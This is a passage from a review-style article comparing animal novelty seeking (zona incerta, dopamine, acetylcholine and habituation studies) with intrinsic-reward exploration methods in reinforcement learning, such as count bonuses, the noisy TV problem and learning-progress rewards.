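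The zona incerta does more than respond to novelty. The review *Zona incerta* describes an experiment in which stimulating the same broad type of neuron made mice binge on food. The effect presumably depends on which cells the experimenter stimulates and where those cells send signals. In *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior*, Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024) found that a route to the cuneiform nucleus, a brainstem area that controls walking and running, promotes exploration in male mice.

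The zona incerta may mainly register movement rather than novelty. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* reports that its inhibitory neurons became active whenever mice moved, whether they were exploring or performing a trained task. Destroying or manipulating the neurons changed how the mice moved but had little effect on how well they performed. To show that the region has a role in novelty seeking, an experiment must compare movements that differ only in whether they lead to something new.

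*A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with four macaques. On each trial, a familiar pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and when the monkey looked at it, a picture replaced it. Some patterns led to a picture the monkey had never seen, and others led to a familiar one. The monkey got the same juice at the same time wherever it looked, and the new pictures never helped it earn more later. All four monkeys were quicker to look at the patterns that led to new pictures, and the three that had a direct choice preferred them. Because the patterns themselves were all familiar, the monkeys must have been responding to the prospect of seeing something new.

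Of 103 neurons in the zona incerta, 22 fired more on trials with novelty and 2 fired less. Many began firing before the eyes moved. The researchers silenced the region with a drug in 11 sessions. The monkeys' bias towards novelty shrank when the pattern was on the side opposite the injection, but not reliably when it was on the same side, so the drug had not simply made them drowsy or bored. In another test, a weak current in the region made the monkeys look sooner at objects on the opposite side. This shows that the region can influence eye movements, but the drug result is better evidence about novelty because silencing the region reduced a difference between two otherwise similar movements.

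To find where the predictions of novelty came from, Ogasawara and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in 17 other regions. The best candidate was a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising and remembering objects. There, 64 of 932 neurons both predicted new pictures and responded when they appeared, the highest share of any region. The signals also arose tens of milliseconds earlier than in the zona incerta and carried less information about where the monkey was about to look. Plausibly, the temporal cortex recognises which patterns lead to something new, and the zona incerta helps turn that prediction into a movement. Neurons in another region, the basal forebrain, responded to new pictures but did not predict them, so a signal that detects novelty is not necessarily what makes an animal seek it.

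### The dispute over dopamine

An older theory held that dopamine neurons add a novelty bonus to the reward prediction error, much as an engineer adds β r_intrinsic to r_task. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, looked for such a bonus in 15 adults. On each trial, participants chose one of four landscape pictures, each with a fixed chance of paying £1. Occasionally, a different picture replaced one of the four. Participants had seen half of the pictures beforehand without learning what any of them paid, so the unseen pictures were no more valuable on average than the familiar ones, and their payoffs were no more uncertain.

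People still tended to try the unseen ones. The model that best fitted their choices started a new picture at an estimated value of 41 pence and an already seen one at 37. This kind of bonus fades without any count of visits, because each choice moves the estimate Q towards the payoff r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If the learning rate α is 0.2, each choice removes a fifth of the remaining optimism, so after ten choices the extra four pence is less than half a penny. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine, followed both the ordinary prediction error and the part due to the novelty bonus. But brain scans can't identify the neurons behind a signal, and Wittmann and colleagues acknowledged that another area might have driven the choices while the striatum reflected them.

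Ogasawara and colleagues measured the neurons more directly in their monkey experiment. They recorded from 32 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons, and 14 of these responded more to unexpected juice than to a cue meaning no juice. Only two responded differently to novelty, one by firing more and the other by firing less. The result was similar in the lateral habenula, where 87 of 158 neurons distinguished juice from no juice and 16 distinguished new from familiar. The sample of dopamine neurons was small and came from only one of the main areas that contain them, so it doesn't rule out a novelty signal elsewhere.

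The two experiments also differed in whether novelty could bring a reward. A new postcard might pay £1, but a new picture never earned the monkeys anything. Ogasawara and colleagues note that dopamine neurons do respond to new objects when an animal hasn't yet learned what they are worth. So dopamine may carry a bonus for novelty that could lead to reward, while the pathway through the zona incerta drives animals to seek novelty for its own sake. This would fit the experiments on advance information, in which dopamine neurons responded to news about juice. The separation is probably incomplete, since *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (2022) points out that the zona incerta also sends strong signals to areas that learn the value of actions.

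An artificial agent with a single intrinsic reward has no such separation. To make it explore useless novelty less while still exploring options that might lead to task reward, a designer would need two bonuses with separate weights.

### Interest that fails to fade

Experimenters usually measure habituation by putting a rodent in an empty arena and tracking how far it travels. A normal mouse covers a lot of ground at first and then settles down. In *Hyperactivity and impaired response habituation in hyperdopaminergic mice*, Zhuang and colleagues (2001) bred mice with a tenth of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, a protein that pumps released dopamine back into cells. Dopamine therefore lingered outside the cells and built up. The mice were as active as normal mice in their home cages, but in new places they were hyperactive and did not habituate properly.

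Two faults in the response to novelty can occur separately. The response may be too strong from the start but still fade at the normal rate, as it would in an agent with a high β, or it may begin at normal strength and fail to fade.

The first fault appears in *Altered dopaminergic firing pattern and novelty response underlie ADHD-like behavior*, which describes mice lacking a protein called SorCS2. During an hour in a new cage, they moved 40 per cent more than normal mice, but their movement declined at a similar rate. In their home cages, they were no more active than normal mice. The second fault appears in *Genetic dissection of medial habenula–interpeduncular nucleus pathway function in mice*, which describes mice without a medial habenula, a brain region next to the lateral habenula. On their first day in a new arena, these mice moved as much as the controls. Over the next three days,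 the controls habituated but these mice didn't.

Dopamine neurons also limit their own signalling. Their D2 autoreceptors detect released dopamine and respond by reducing further release and speeding up dopamine's removal. In *Acute Depletion of D2 Receptors from the Rat Substantia Nigra*, Budygin, Oleson and colleagues (2017) used a virus to cut the RNA that cells use to make D2 receptors by about 90 per cent in the substantia nigra of adult rats, one of the main areas containing dopamine neurons. The treatment also more than halved the maximum rate at which the rats' brains cleared dopamine, so the effect partly resembled a loss of transporters.

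The rats spent an hour in the same arena each week. By weeks five to eight, the treated rats were travelling about three times as far as the controls, 165 metres against 53. The difference was small at first and grew as the controls settled down:

| Time in the arena | Control rats | Rats with fewer D2 receptors |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | 13.3 m | 16.8 m |
| 5–10 minutes | 7.5 m | 13.3 m |
| 10–15 minutes | 4.7 m | 12.1 m |
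| 20–25 minutes | 2.8 m | 12.7 m |
| 40–45 minutes | 2.6 m | 15.4 m |
| 55–60 minutes | 3.1 m | 15.3 m |

The difference in the first five minutes was not statistically significant. The treated rats varied greatly. They averaged 184 metres in the last week, with a standard error of about 60 metres, so a few very active animals may account for much of the effect.

However, the arena was familiar, because the rats had spent an hour there on each of three days before surgery and returned every week afterwards. The experiment therefore shows a loss of habituation within each visit, but not a stronger response to new places. Budygin and colleagues also describe two earlier lines of mice bred without these autoreceptors, with conflicting results. One line was hyperactive in both new and familiar places, although it still slowed down during each session. The other was hyperactive only in new places.

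A milder change produced a clearer response to novelty. Murray, Diaz-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *D2 autoreceptors gate vulnerability to cocaine use disorder*, bred mice that had lost only some of their autoreceptors. These mice moved more than controls in a new arena but not in their home cages. Mice with fewer D2 receptors on the striatal cells that receive dopamine explored less than controls, and mice with both changes explored about as much as controls. Exploration therefore depends on where the receptors are, not simply on the amount of dopamine signalling.

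Dopamine could influence how vigorously an animal acts on a novelty signal, and for how long, without carrying the signal itself. That could explain why changing dopamine affects behaviour in new places, even if dopamine neurons barely respond to useless novelty.

### Running is not curiosity

A mouse may move around an arena because it is curious, restless or looking for a way out, and an arena test can't distinguish between these reasons. Normal activity in the home cage helps to rule out general restlessness, and Zhuang's mice, Murray's mice and the mice without SorCS2 all show it.

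Herborg, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Mouse model of atypical DAT deficiency syndrome uncovers dopamine dysfunction*, studied mice with two mutations that cut dopamine uptake by about 75 per cent. These mice travelled more than three times as far as normal mice during two hours in a new arena and showed no sign of settling. But they were also hyperactive throughout eight and a half days in cages where nothing was new, so the arena result alone is weak evidence about curiosity.

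Herborg and colleagues put the mice on a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. The mutant mice walked no further than normal mice but spent almost three times as long dipping their heads over the open edges. Head dipping is a better measure than walking because it looks more like investigation. It might also reflect less fear of the drop, since the mutants spent more time on the open arms too.

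Drug experiments also suggest that a drug can reduce running without reducing exploration. In *Alpha-methyl-para-tyrosine and amphetamine ameliorate hyperactivity in a novel mouse model*, mice with a different transporter mutation travelled 113 metres in a new arena, against 33 for normal mice, and a drug that blocks dopamine production reduced their hyperactivity. The review *Animal models for bipolar disorder* reports that the same drug eased some of the abnormalities in mice with a tenth of the normal amount of transporter, but not their excessive exploration. The mice and measures differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

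Rats with no dopamine transporter have excess dopamine, but they can still learn to ignore novelty when it isn't rewarded. In *A New Paradigm for Training Hyperactive Dopamine Transporter Knockout Rats*, Kurzina, Volnova and colleagues (2021) taught such rats to move familiar objects to get food and to leave new, unrewarded objects alone. These rats do have trouble changing other habits, as Belskaya, Kurzina and colleagues (2024) found in *Rats Lacking the Dopamine Transporter Display Inflexibility in Innate and Learned Behavior*.

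The arena studies also don't measure what an animal loses by exploring. A mouse that keeps walking around an empty box isn't missing a meal, so we can't call its drive miscalibrated. An experiment in *Thorndike's Law 2.0* did measure a loss, using mice with raised dopamine that had to earn all their food by pressing two levers in their cages. One lever always needed 20 presses per pellet. The other needed more as the experiment went on, eventually 250, and the levers swapped roles every 20 to 40 minutes. The review *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* appears to report the outcome, although it describes the mice as having too little dopamine. Normal mice concentrated on the lever that needed fewer presses, while the altered mice divided their presses about equally. When the other lever needed 250 presses, an equal split would take about 37 presses per pellet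 instead of 20. But both levers were familiar, so the extra work came from a weaker attachment to the better option rather than from an attraction to novelty.

The evidence on what starts an investigation supports conclusions about curiosity better than the dopamine evidence does, because it comes from animals choosing between new and familiar things. The dopamine evidence shows more clearly that activity can fail to fade than why the animal keeps moving.

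### Counting visits

The simplest artificial counterpart of habituation is a count. The agent records how often it has visited each state, and on the nth visit it receives a weighted bonus of

β/√n

The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action, because the typical error in its estimate of the action's average reward shrinks at the same rate. For example, an action that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of the estimate is 0.1 after 25 tries and 0.05 after 100.

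Suppose the agent can either work at a task that gives a reward of 1 per step or examine a new object that gives only the bonus, which is β/√n on the nth visit. The object is more rewarding while β/√n is greater than 1, which lasts for about β² visits. At β = 5, the bonus is 5 on the first visit, 2.5 on the fourth and 1 on the 25th, when it equals the task reward. At β = 10, the object stays more rewarding for about 100 visits, so doubling the weight makes the distraction last four times as long. With a bonus of β/n, which fades faster, the same two weights would distract the agent for only about 5 and 10 visits.

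In a long run, 100 visits to one object are a small loss, but the agent may meet many objects, and the count limits only the time spent on each. At β = 10, an agent that finds a new object every 100 steps never has a reason to work, even though its interest in each object fades as the designer intended. Whether a given β is too high therefore depends on how quickly the environment supplies new things. The arena experiments cannot show this problem because an empty box soon runs out of novelty.

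The control rats' behaviour resembled a count in some ways. The distance they covered fell from 13.3 metres in the first five minutes to 2.8 metres in the fifth five-minute period, close to the 2.7 metres that a decline in proportion to 1/n would give. It then levelled off near 3 metres instead of continuing to fall. Distance is only a rough indicator of interest, so this match may be a coincidence.

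By the fifth week, the rats had already spent seven hours in the arena, yet they still began each session with a burst of activity. A simple count of past visits would not explain this, so some of their interest must have recovered during the week. That recovery could be useful outside the laboratory, where a place may change while an animal is away. An agent with a permanent count would not have this renewed interest to make it check again.

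### Bonuses that never fade

A count works only if the agent recognises that it has been somewhere before. Suppose an agent counts exact camera images and there is a clock in view. The image changes every second, so the agent may sit in the same room all day and record each view as new. The formula is still correct, but the agent is counting images when it should count places, so every n is 1 and the bonus stays at β.

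The obvious fix is to group similar images and count visits to each group. If the groups are too narrow, the clock still makes the room look new. If they are too broad, the agent may count a room with an unopened door as already explored and stop investigating before it has learned anything. Animals face the same problem. The monkeys' temporal cortex had to treat a picture as familiar whichever side of the screen it appeared on, and still treat a different picture as new.

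The two bonuses that Malegaonkar and colleagues tested restart by design because they measure novelty within an episode, so a square that the agent had visited a thousand times could earn a bonus again in the next one. This helps when the agent must search afresh each time, but long training doesn't by itself remove the bonus, which can keep pulling the agent away from a path it already knows.

A bonus can also return because the agent forgets. Many systems train a neural network and treat its errors as a sign of novelty, instead of keeping a table of counts. Training the network on new places can make it forget old ones. Its errors on the old places then rise, and the agent goes back to places it had finished exploring. Randomness, as in the noisy TV problem, is harder to deal with because a better memory doesn't help.

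### A brake on the drive's own output

Autoreceptors may provide another kind of protection. Habituation depends on what the animal has met before, while an autoreceptor limits its own cell's dopamine release in response to how much the cell has already released, whatever the cause. This limit seems to matter most when the cell is strongly stimulated. In Murray's mice, losing some autoreceptors did not significantly change the dopamine released by a single electrical pulse, but a rapid train of pulses released 4.5 times as much as a single pulse, compared with 3.8 times in controls.

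An artificial agent could have a similar limit on its intrinsic reward. Suppose the visible clock keeps an agent's weighted bonus at 2 per step, while the task reward is 1 per step. With no limit, the agent never works. If the agent can receive at most 20 points of bonus in each block of 100 steps, it watches the clock for 10 steps, reaches the limit and works for the other 90. It then collects 90 per cent of the available task reward, even though its count has failed completely.

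The limit also guarantees a maximum loss of work. In this example, the agent stops working only when a step's bonus is worth more than 1, so with an allowance of 20 it loses fewer than 20 steps of work in each 100. The designer doesn't need to know which object will distract the agent or why it still seems new. With a count alone, the loss depends on how many new things the agent meets and whether it recognises them later.

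The allowance slows exploration when novelty is useful. At β = 5, an agent with a working count would normally examine a new object 24 times in a row before the task became equally attractive. Those visits earn about 42 points of bonus, so an allowance of 20 per block makes the agent spread them over three blocks. The limit may be worthwhile in a familiar environment but harmful at the beginning of training, before the agent has found any task reward.

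An agent with a limit would still need the count. Without it, the agent would spend its whole allowance on the clock in every block, and might never look at anything else. The count directs the agent's interest towards things it hasn't examined, and the limit restricts the damage if the count is wrong. The agent must also be able to see how much of its allowance is left. Otherwise, watching the clock would seem to yield 2 on some steps and nothing on others, and the agent couldn't learn when to stop.

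Autoreceptors limit dopamine release whatever its cause, including an unexpected meal, so strengthening them might weaken learning about food as well as interest in new things. An engineer can limit the intrinsic reward, β r_intrinsic, without changing the task reward, r_task, provided the agent receives the two separately before adding them.

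## Telling noise from what can be learned

An agent that counts visits to each state can mistake a familiar room for a new one whenever a visible clock changes, until it learns to recognise the room regardless of the time shown. This solution doesn't work for the noisy TV problem, in which a screen of static traps a curious agent, because static has no underlying pattern to recognise. The problem is hard because static and a foreign language both baffle a newcomer, but an agent with a good exploration drive should lose interest only in the static, since the language can be learned.

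### Why randomness keeps paying

Suppose an agent lives in a house with eight rooms and a television. Each press of the remote control brings up one of 50 pictures at random.

If the intrinsic reward is surprise, the rooms soon stop giving the agent any reward, because it learns what it will see in each. At the television, even the best possible prediction gives every picture a probability of 1 in 50, so each press still has a surprise of −ln(1/50), or about 3.9, after a million presses. The agent's estimate of the value of pressing rises, so it presses more often, and no later experience lowers the estimate.

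Novelty has a similar effect for a different reason. The agent has seen the television many times, but it has rarely seen any one picture. If it has divided its time equally between the rooms and the television, each room makes up 1/16 of its experience and each picture 1/100, so a room has a novelty of 2.8 and a picture 4.6. The two become equal only when the agent has seen every room and every picture equally often, which means spending 50/58 of its time, or 86 per cent, at the television.

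A bonus that fades with the number of visits would eventually run out, but 50 times more slowly than for a single object. With real static it would hardly fade, because even a screen of 20 by 20 black or white dots has about 10^120 possible images.

Information gain runs out much sooner, because the only thing to learn from the television is how often each picture appears. After N presses, the average information gain from the next press is roughly 49/(2N), where 49 is one less than the number of pictures. After 1,000 presses, the gain is about 0.02, while the surprise is still 3.9.

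An agent rewarded for learning progress can earn only a limited reward from noise. Suppose each dot on a screen takes a uniformly random brightness between 0 and 1. An untrained network that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 1/3. The best prediction is 0.5, which lowers the error to 1/12. If progress is measured as the drop in the logarithm of the error, the agent earns a total of ln 4, or about 1.39, and no further reward once it has learned to predict 0.5.

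More data can remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides a model's average prediction error into noise in the world, the model's built-in limitations, and mistakes due to having seen too little data. A curious agent should look for the third kind of error, but it observes only the total. What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π follow a rule, but they are as unpredictable as dice rolls to a network that can't discover it.

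Noise can strongly attract an agent. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes an agent that received a bonus equal to its prediction error as it explored a grid in which half the cells were noisy. Early in training, 11.2 per cent of its visits were to the learnable half. By step 15,000 that share had fallen to almost zero, and it stayed there for the rest of the run.

Two early remedies worked only partly. Inverse dynamics curiosity makes the agent predict only the features of the world that its own actions affect. This helps with a television that plays by itself, but not if the agent holds the remote control, because pressing a button affects the screen. In random network distillation, the agent tries to predict, from the current image, the output of a second network whose settings never change, instead of predicting what comes next. The error is small for familiar images and large for new ones,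 so a screen that keeps producing new images still attracts the agent.

### A random region that people kept visiting

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) tested whether people have the same weakness. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs below each image. Three images were goals worth money, six formed a path to the goals, two were traps that made people lose their progress along the path, and the other 50 formed a random region with no money in it. One disc on the path's fourth image led to a random image in the region. Inside the region, two discs led to another random image there, and the third always led back to the path. The network has the same proportions as the house with eight rooms and 50 pictures, so someone who sought only novelty would end up spending most of their time in the region.

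Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers built the network so that each person would, in practice, reach only one of them. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first success, people who had found the 2-franc goal had a good reason to look for a better one, unlike those who had found the 4-franc goal.

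The 2-franc group took the longest to return to their goal and spent the most time in the random region. Their searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second, although they had found nothing. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region. They hadn't simply forgotten the way, since all three groups did much better than chance when they drew a map of the network afterwards. Of the 57 people, 30 reproduced the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

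The researchers fitted four models to the choices. Three included an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model fit most people's choices best, followed by the information-gain model. In the final round, the novelty model predicted more than 60 per cent of individual clicks, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Its record of past visits fades over time, so an image that someone hasn't seen for a while becomes novel again.

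Brains therefore don't fully solve the noisy TV problem, at least when the viewer can change the channel. The researchers compare the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media. People might well lose interest in plain static that they could only watch. Exploring for longer also didn't reduce people's pay, which depended only on which goals they reached. Someone in the 4-franc group who wandered for half an hour still left with 20 francs, so we know that the attraction persists, but not how much money people would give up for it. The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers present it as a summary of people's choices, not necessarily of what happens in their brains.

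Hope of a better goal clearly mattered. One possible reason is that participants believed an untried disc could lead to 4 francs. Such a belief should weaken with failure, and the supplement to *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* shows that it does in the model without intrinsic reward. In that model, the reward an agent expects from an action it has tried C times without success is proportional to 1/(k + C), where k reflects its prior beliefs. The agent eventually gives up on the random region. The 2-franc group showed no sign of giving up, but four more rounds may have been too few for them to lose hope.

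Alternatively, optimism may increase the weight on novelty. The novelty model keeps separate estimates of future money and future novelty, and multiplies each by its own weight before choosing. The ratio of the novelty weight to the money weight serves as β. The researchers let these weights differ between the 2-, 3- and 4-franc groups, so the model assumes rather than tests that optimism changes them. It also holds the weights constant from the second round to the fifth, so it can't represent optimism that fades.

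People may rely on novelty, even though information gain avoids the trap, because novelty has other benefits. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with six kinds of intrinsic reward in many artificial environments. With few exceptions, information gain was best for finding every state and for building an accurate model of the environment. Novelty was best for visiting all the states evenly, which matters in a world that changes. Agents that combined the two came close to the best result on all three measures and were also good at collecting task reward. The time people spent in the random region may be a side effect of a drive that keeps them checking for changes.

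### Acetylcholine and expected noise

Animals may still have part of a solution: a signal for how much unpredictability to expect. In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) proposed that this signal is acetylcholine, which adjusts how neurons across the cortex respond to their inputs. It signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of something familiar, such as a bus that is late one day in five. They linked a different chemical, norepinephrine, to unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the rules seem to have changed, for example because the bus has stopped coming.

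In their model, an animal uses a cue to predict where something will appear. ACh stands for the estimated probability that the cue is wrong, and NE for the animal's doubt that it is still following the right cue. The animal should conclude that the rules have changed when

NE > ACh/(0.5 + ACh)

The threshold is about 0.02 for a cue that fails 1 per cent of the time, so a single failure may be enough for the animal to look for a new rule. The threshold is 0.375 for a cue that fails 30 per cent of the time, so the animal should tolerate several failures before looking for one.

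Some drug experiments fit the proposal. Animals respond faster when a cue correctly shows where a target will appear than when it misleads them, and the difference indicates how much they trust the cue. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine at some receptors, reduced the difference, while scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine at others, increased it. Both effects were stronger at higher doses.

An animal may distrust a cue because the cue is random or because the animal hasn't seen it often enough. Yu and Dayan's theory doesn't separate these cases. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggested that acetylcholine signals only the randomness, and designed a test for mice in a virtual corridor. One zone would always send the mouse to the same place, and another would send it somewhere random. With repeated visits, acetylcholine should stay high in the random zone if it signals randomness, but fall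 in both zones if it signals the mouse's ignorance.

A more recent experiment changed acetylcholine directly. Tu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty*, let hungry mice run between two feeding sites by either of two paths. A puff of air hit them on 75 per cent of runs along one path and 25 per cent along the other. With each puff, the researchers used light to stimulate acetylcholine-releasing fibres in the prefrontal cortex of 18 mice. In 14 control mice, these fibres lacked the light-sensitive protein, so the light did not stimulate them.

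The untreated mice learned to prefer the safer path and to stay on it after an occasional puff. The stimulated mice kept switching to the riskier path after a single puff on the safer one, and after five days they still had no clear preference. When one path always had a puff and the other never did, the stimulated mice learned as well as the untreated mice. So they could learn about threats, but they treated a rare bad result as a reason to switch.

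This shows that acetylcholine affects how mice handle noise. But if more acetylcholine simply made mice expect more noise, they should have ignored a stray puff. The theory may still be right, because Yu and Dayan also think acetylcholine speeds up learning about unreliable cues, and Tu and colleagues note that too much of it can be as harmful as too little. The stimulation also produced short bursts, whereas an estimate of a cue's reliability should change slowly.

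Recordings complicate the picture further. *Cholinergic activity reflects reward expectations and predicts behavioral responses* (Hegedüs, Sviatkó and colleagues, 2022) found that acetylcholine neurons in mice responded more to cues that were often followed by a reward. A pure noise signal should be strongest for a cue that is followed by a reward half the time. In *Chronic nicotine increases midbrain dopamine neuron activity* (2021), mice on nicotine explored less and went more often to the places most likely to give a reward. But changing the activity of dopamine neurons directly had similar effects, so nicotine may not have acted through a signal of uncertainty.

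### Subtracting the noise

An artificial agent can use the idea whether or not it is right about brains. Mavor-Parker and colleagues built what they called aleatoric mapping agents in 2021. The agent's network makes two predictions for each pixel of the next image, its value and how far off that value is likely to be. The bonus is the average over all pixels of

(s′ − ŝ′)² − ησ̂²

where s′ is the pixel's actual value, ŝ′ the predicted value, σ̂² the predicted squared error and η a number that sets how much of it to subtract.

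The network can't escape its errors by predicting enormous uncertainty everywhere, because its training minimises

(s′ − ŝ′)²/σ̂² + log σ̂²

A larger σ̂² shrinks the first term but raises the second. The best value of σ̂² is the average squared error. For a dot of random brightness, both settle at 1/12, and with η = 1 the bonus averages zero. With η = 2, which the researchers used in two video games, the bonus averages −1/12, so the agent gets a small penalty for watching static.

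In a simple grid world, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An ordinary curious agent explored far less when this action was available, but the aleatoric agent was almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, inverse dynamics curiosity and random network distillation did better than the aleatoric agent when there was no noise, but both were vulnerable once the agent could switch noise on.

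The predicted error doesn't show where an error comes from. If a pattern is learnable but difficult, the network may treat its early errors as noise, and the agent then loses the reward that would have kept it studying the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to remove only the noise. They add that its estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs them.

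The Atari game *Bank Heist* also contains a noisy TV, a source of randomness, that the experimenters hadn't added. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. An agent with inverse dynamics curiosity kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the banks' locations or the explosions. New banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, so this agent got a high score. The aleatoric version ignored the noise and saw more of the maze, but scored poorly.

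### Rewarding improvement

Learning progress avoids having to estimate the noise, because noise contributes equally on average to the error before and after an update and so should cancel on average. In a single comparison, the two errors may come from different bursts of static, and their difference may be positive or negative by luck. *Curiosity-Critic* reports that a version based on single samples gave false rewards in noisy cells and could do worse than moving at random.

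Hou and colleagues deal with this by training a second network to predict the old model's average error in a given situation. In their method, learning progress monitoring, the reward is that prediction minus the new model's actual error. They prove that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, under certain assumptions, including that the noise has a bell-shaped distribution. Comparing against a single earlier error doesn't have this guarantee and can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

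The first experiment compared a picture that always stayed the same with one that changed into a random digit. The reward from both pictures fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric agent's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero. In the meantime they differed between the two pictures, so an agent using them would have been drawn to the random digits for a while.

One experiment tested seven methods in a version of Mountain Car with an extra action that froze the car and produced random readings. It measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. The ensemble method trains several networks on the same data and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. With enough data, all the networks predict the same average for the random readings, so their disagreement disappears.

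| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least performance to noise, but its lead over the ensemble is small compared with the variation between its five runs. Without noise, it ranked fifth of the seven methods. A designer who knows that an environment has little randomness might do better with one of the simpler methods.

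The advantage was clearer in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. Agents using learning progress reached more places than those using any other method, averaging 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle brought up random photographs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, their bonus faded as they ran out of things to learn, then jumped when they entered a new area after about 20 million steps. They were scoring by then, while the other methods needed at least 40 million steps to reach similar scores.

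The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also copes with noise. It learns which states tend to follow one another, and it visited every cell of a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region.

### The alarm that may never ring

Counting visited places is a reasonable measure of exploration in a maze, but it doesn't show how much an agent has learned. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. One way of acting explores at least as well as another if an agent acting the first way could use its records to reproduce what it would have seen by acting the second way. The agent may collect records for any length of time, but its method for reproducing those observations must work whatever the world is like.

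Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays dark. In play mode, it doesn't get the answer, but the display stays on. From then on, readings from the display alternate with readings that show whether the alarm is ringing. In play mode, the agent's choice of button decides which of two digits the display shows, and a fair coin toss decides the colour. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

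Inspecting is a strictly better way to explore than playing. An agent that inspected can reproduce everything a player would have seen by tossing its own coins for the colours and copying its alarm readings. A player can't reproduce the answer from inspection mode, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent. The player can only guess, and may be wrong half the time.

Three common rewards nevertheless favour playing:

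- **Count.** The display and alarm readings use four possible labels, and the nth appearance of a label gives 1/√n. After inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but the label for "off" or "silent", and 100 readings are worth about 19. A player can spread half of its readings over two other labels and collect about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policy skips inspection in every run of 64 or more readings.
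- **Surprise.** Both choices give 2 bits at the start, because the answer and a random output are equally hard to predict. After that, every colour on the display adds another bit. The agent always plays if it discounts later rewards.
- **Empowerment.** This reward measures how much influence the agent's actions have on what it observes later. Two buttons that produce two different digits give it 1 bit of influence, and a dark display gives none. The agent plays to keep control of the digits, even though it already knows exactly what the buttons do.

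Information gain passes the test if the agent discounts later rewards at all. With the prior beliefs in the example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately, while a player removes both gradually by listening. An agent that doesn't discount has no reason to prefer either, because both remove 2 bits in total.

How a reward measures changes in belief also matters. In a second example, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so an agent rewarded for it correctly chooses the first. Suppose the reward is instead the total change in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, adding up rises and falls, which passed the alarm test. Learning everything at once then earns 1.875, while each of the three smaller steps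 earns 1, for a total of 3. The agent chooses the second option and learns less, because its beliefs change more times.

Information gain has a more general guarantee. If the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each of them some probability, total undiscounted information gain rises with every strict improvement in exploration. The same is true of a related reward based on squared changes in probability. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that has this property for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in every case. Compression progress, a relative of learning progress that rewards shorter descriptions of past experience, does not always have this property. In an example with two buttons, one of the policies that maximise it explores worse than it could.

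These results concern the policy that would maximise each reward, not what an agent learns to do in training. An agent with a count bonus may still explore most mazes well, as many have. The alarm environment shows which behaviour the bonus rewards most when the most varied observations are not the most informative.

The standard also doesn't account for what the information is for. Suppose the agent earned a point of task reward each time the display showed a certain digit. Inspection turns the display off permanently, so the agent that explores best by this standard would earn nothing, while the agents that fail the test could earn a point at every reading. If the task reward instead depended on knowing from the outset whether the alarm would ever ring, inspection would be the right choice.

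## Weighing novelty against danger

The random screens and silent alarms could not hurt the agents that watched them, but in the wild a new object may be poisonous or have a predator waiting beside it. Neophobia, the avoidance of new things, protects animals from these dangers. It works from the first encounter, whereas habituation reduces an animal's interest in an object only after some experience of it.

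Wariness also has costs. Schaffer, Caicoya and colleagues (2021), in *Neophobia in 10 ungulate species*, note that wary animals are less likely to eat something toxic or meet a predator, but may miss new food and spend more energy keeping watch. They offered zoo animals, from giraffes to goats, familiar food in two places, one next to an unfamiliar plastic object. Animals with closer ties to their group were warier of the object. The researchers had predicted this because such animals can share other group members' food and so have less to gain from trying something new.

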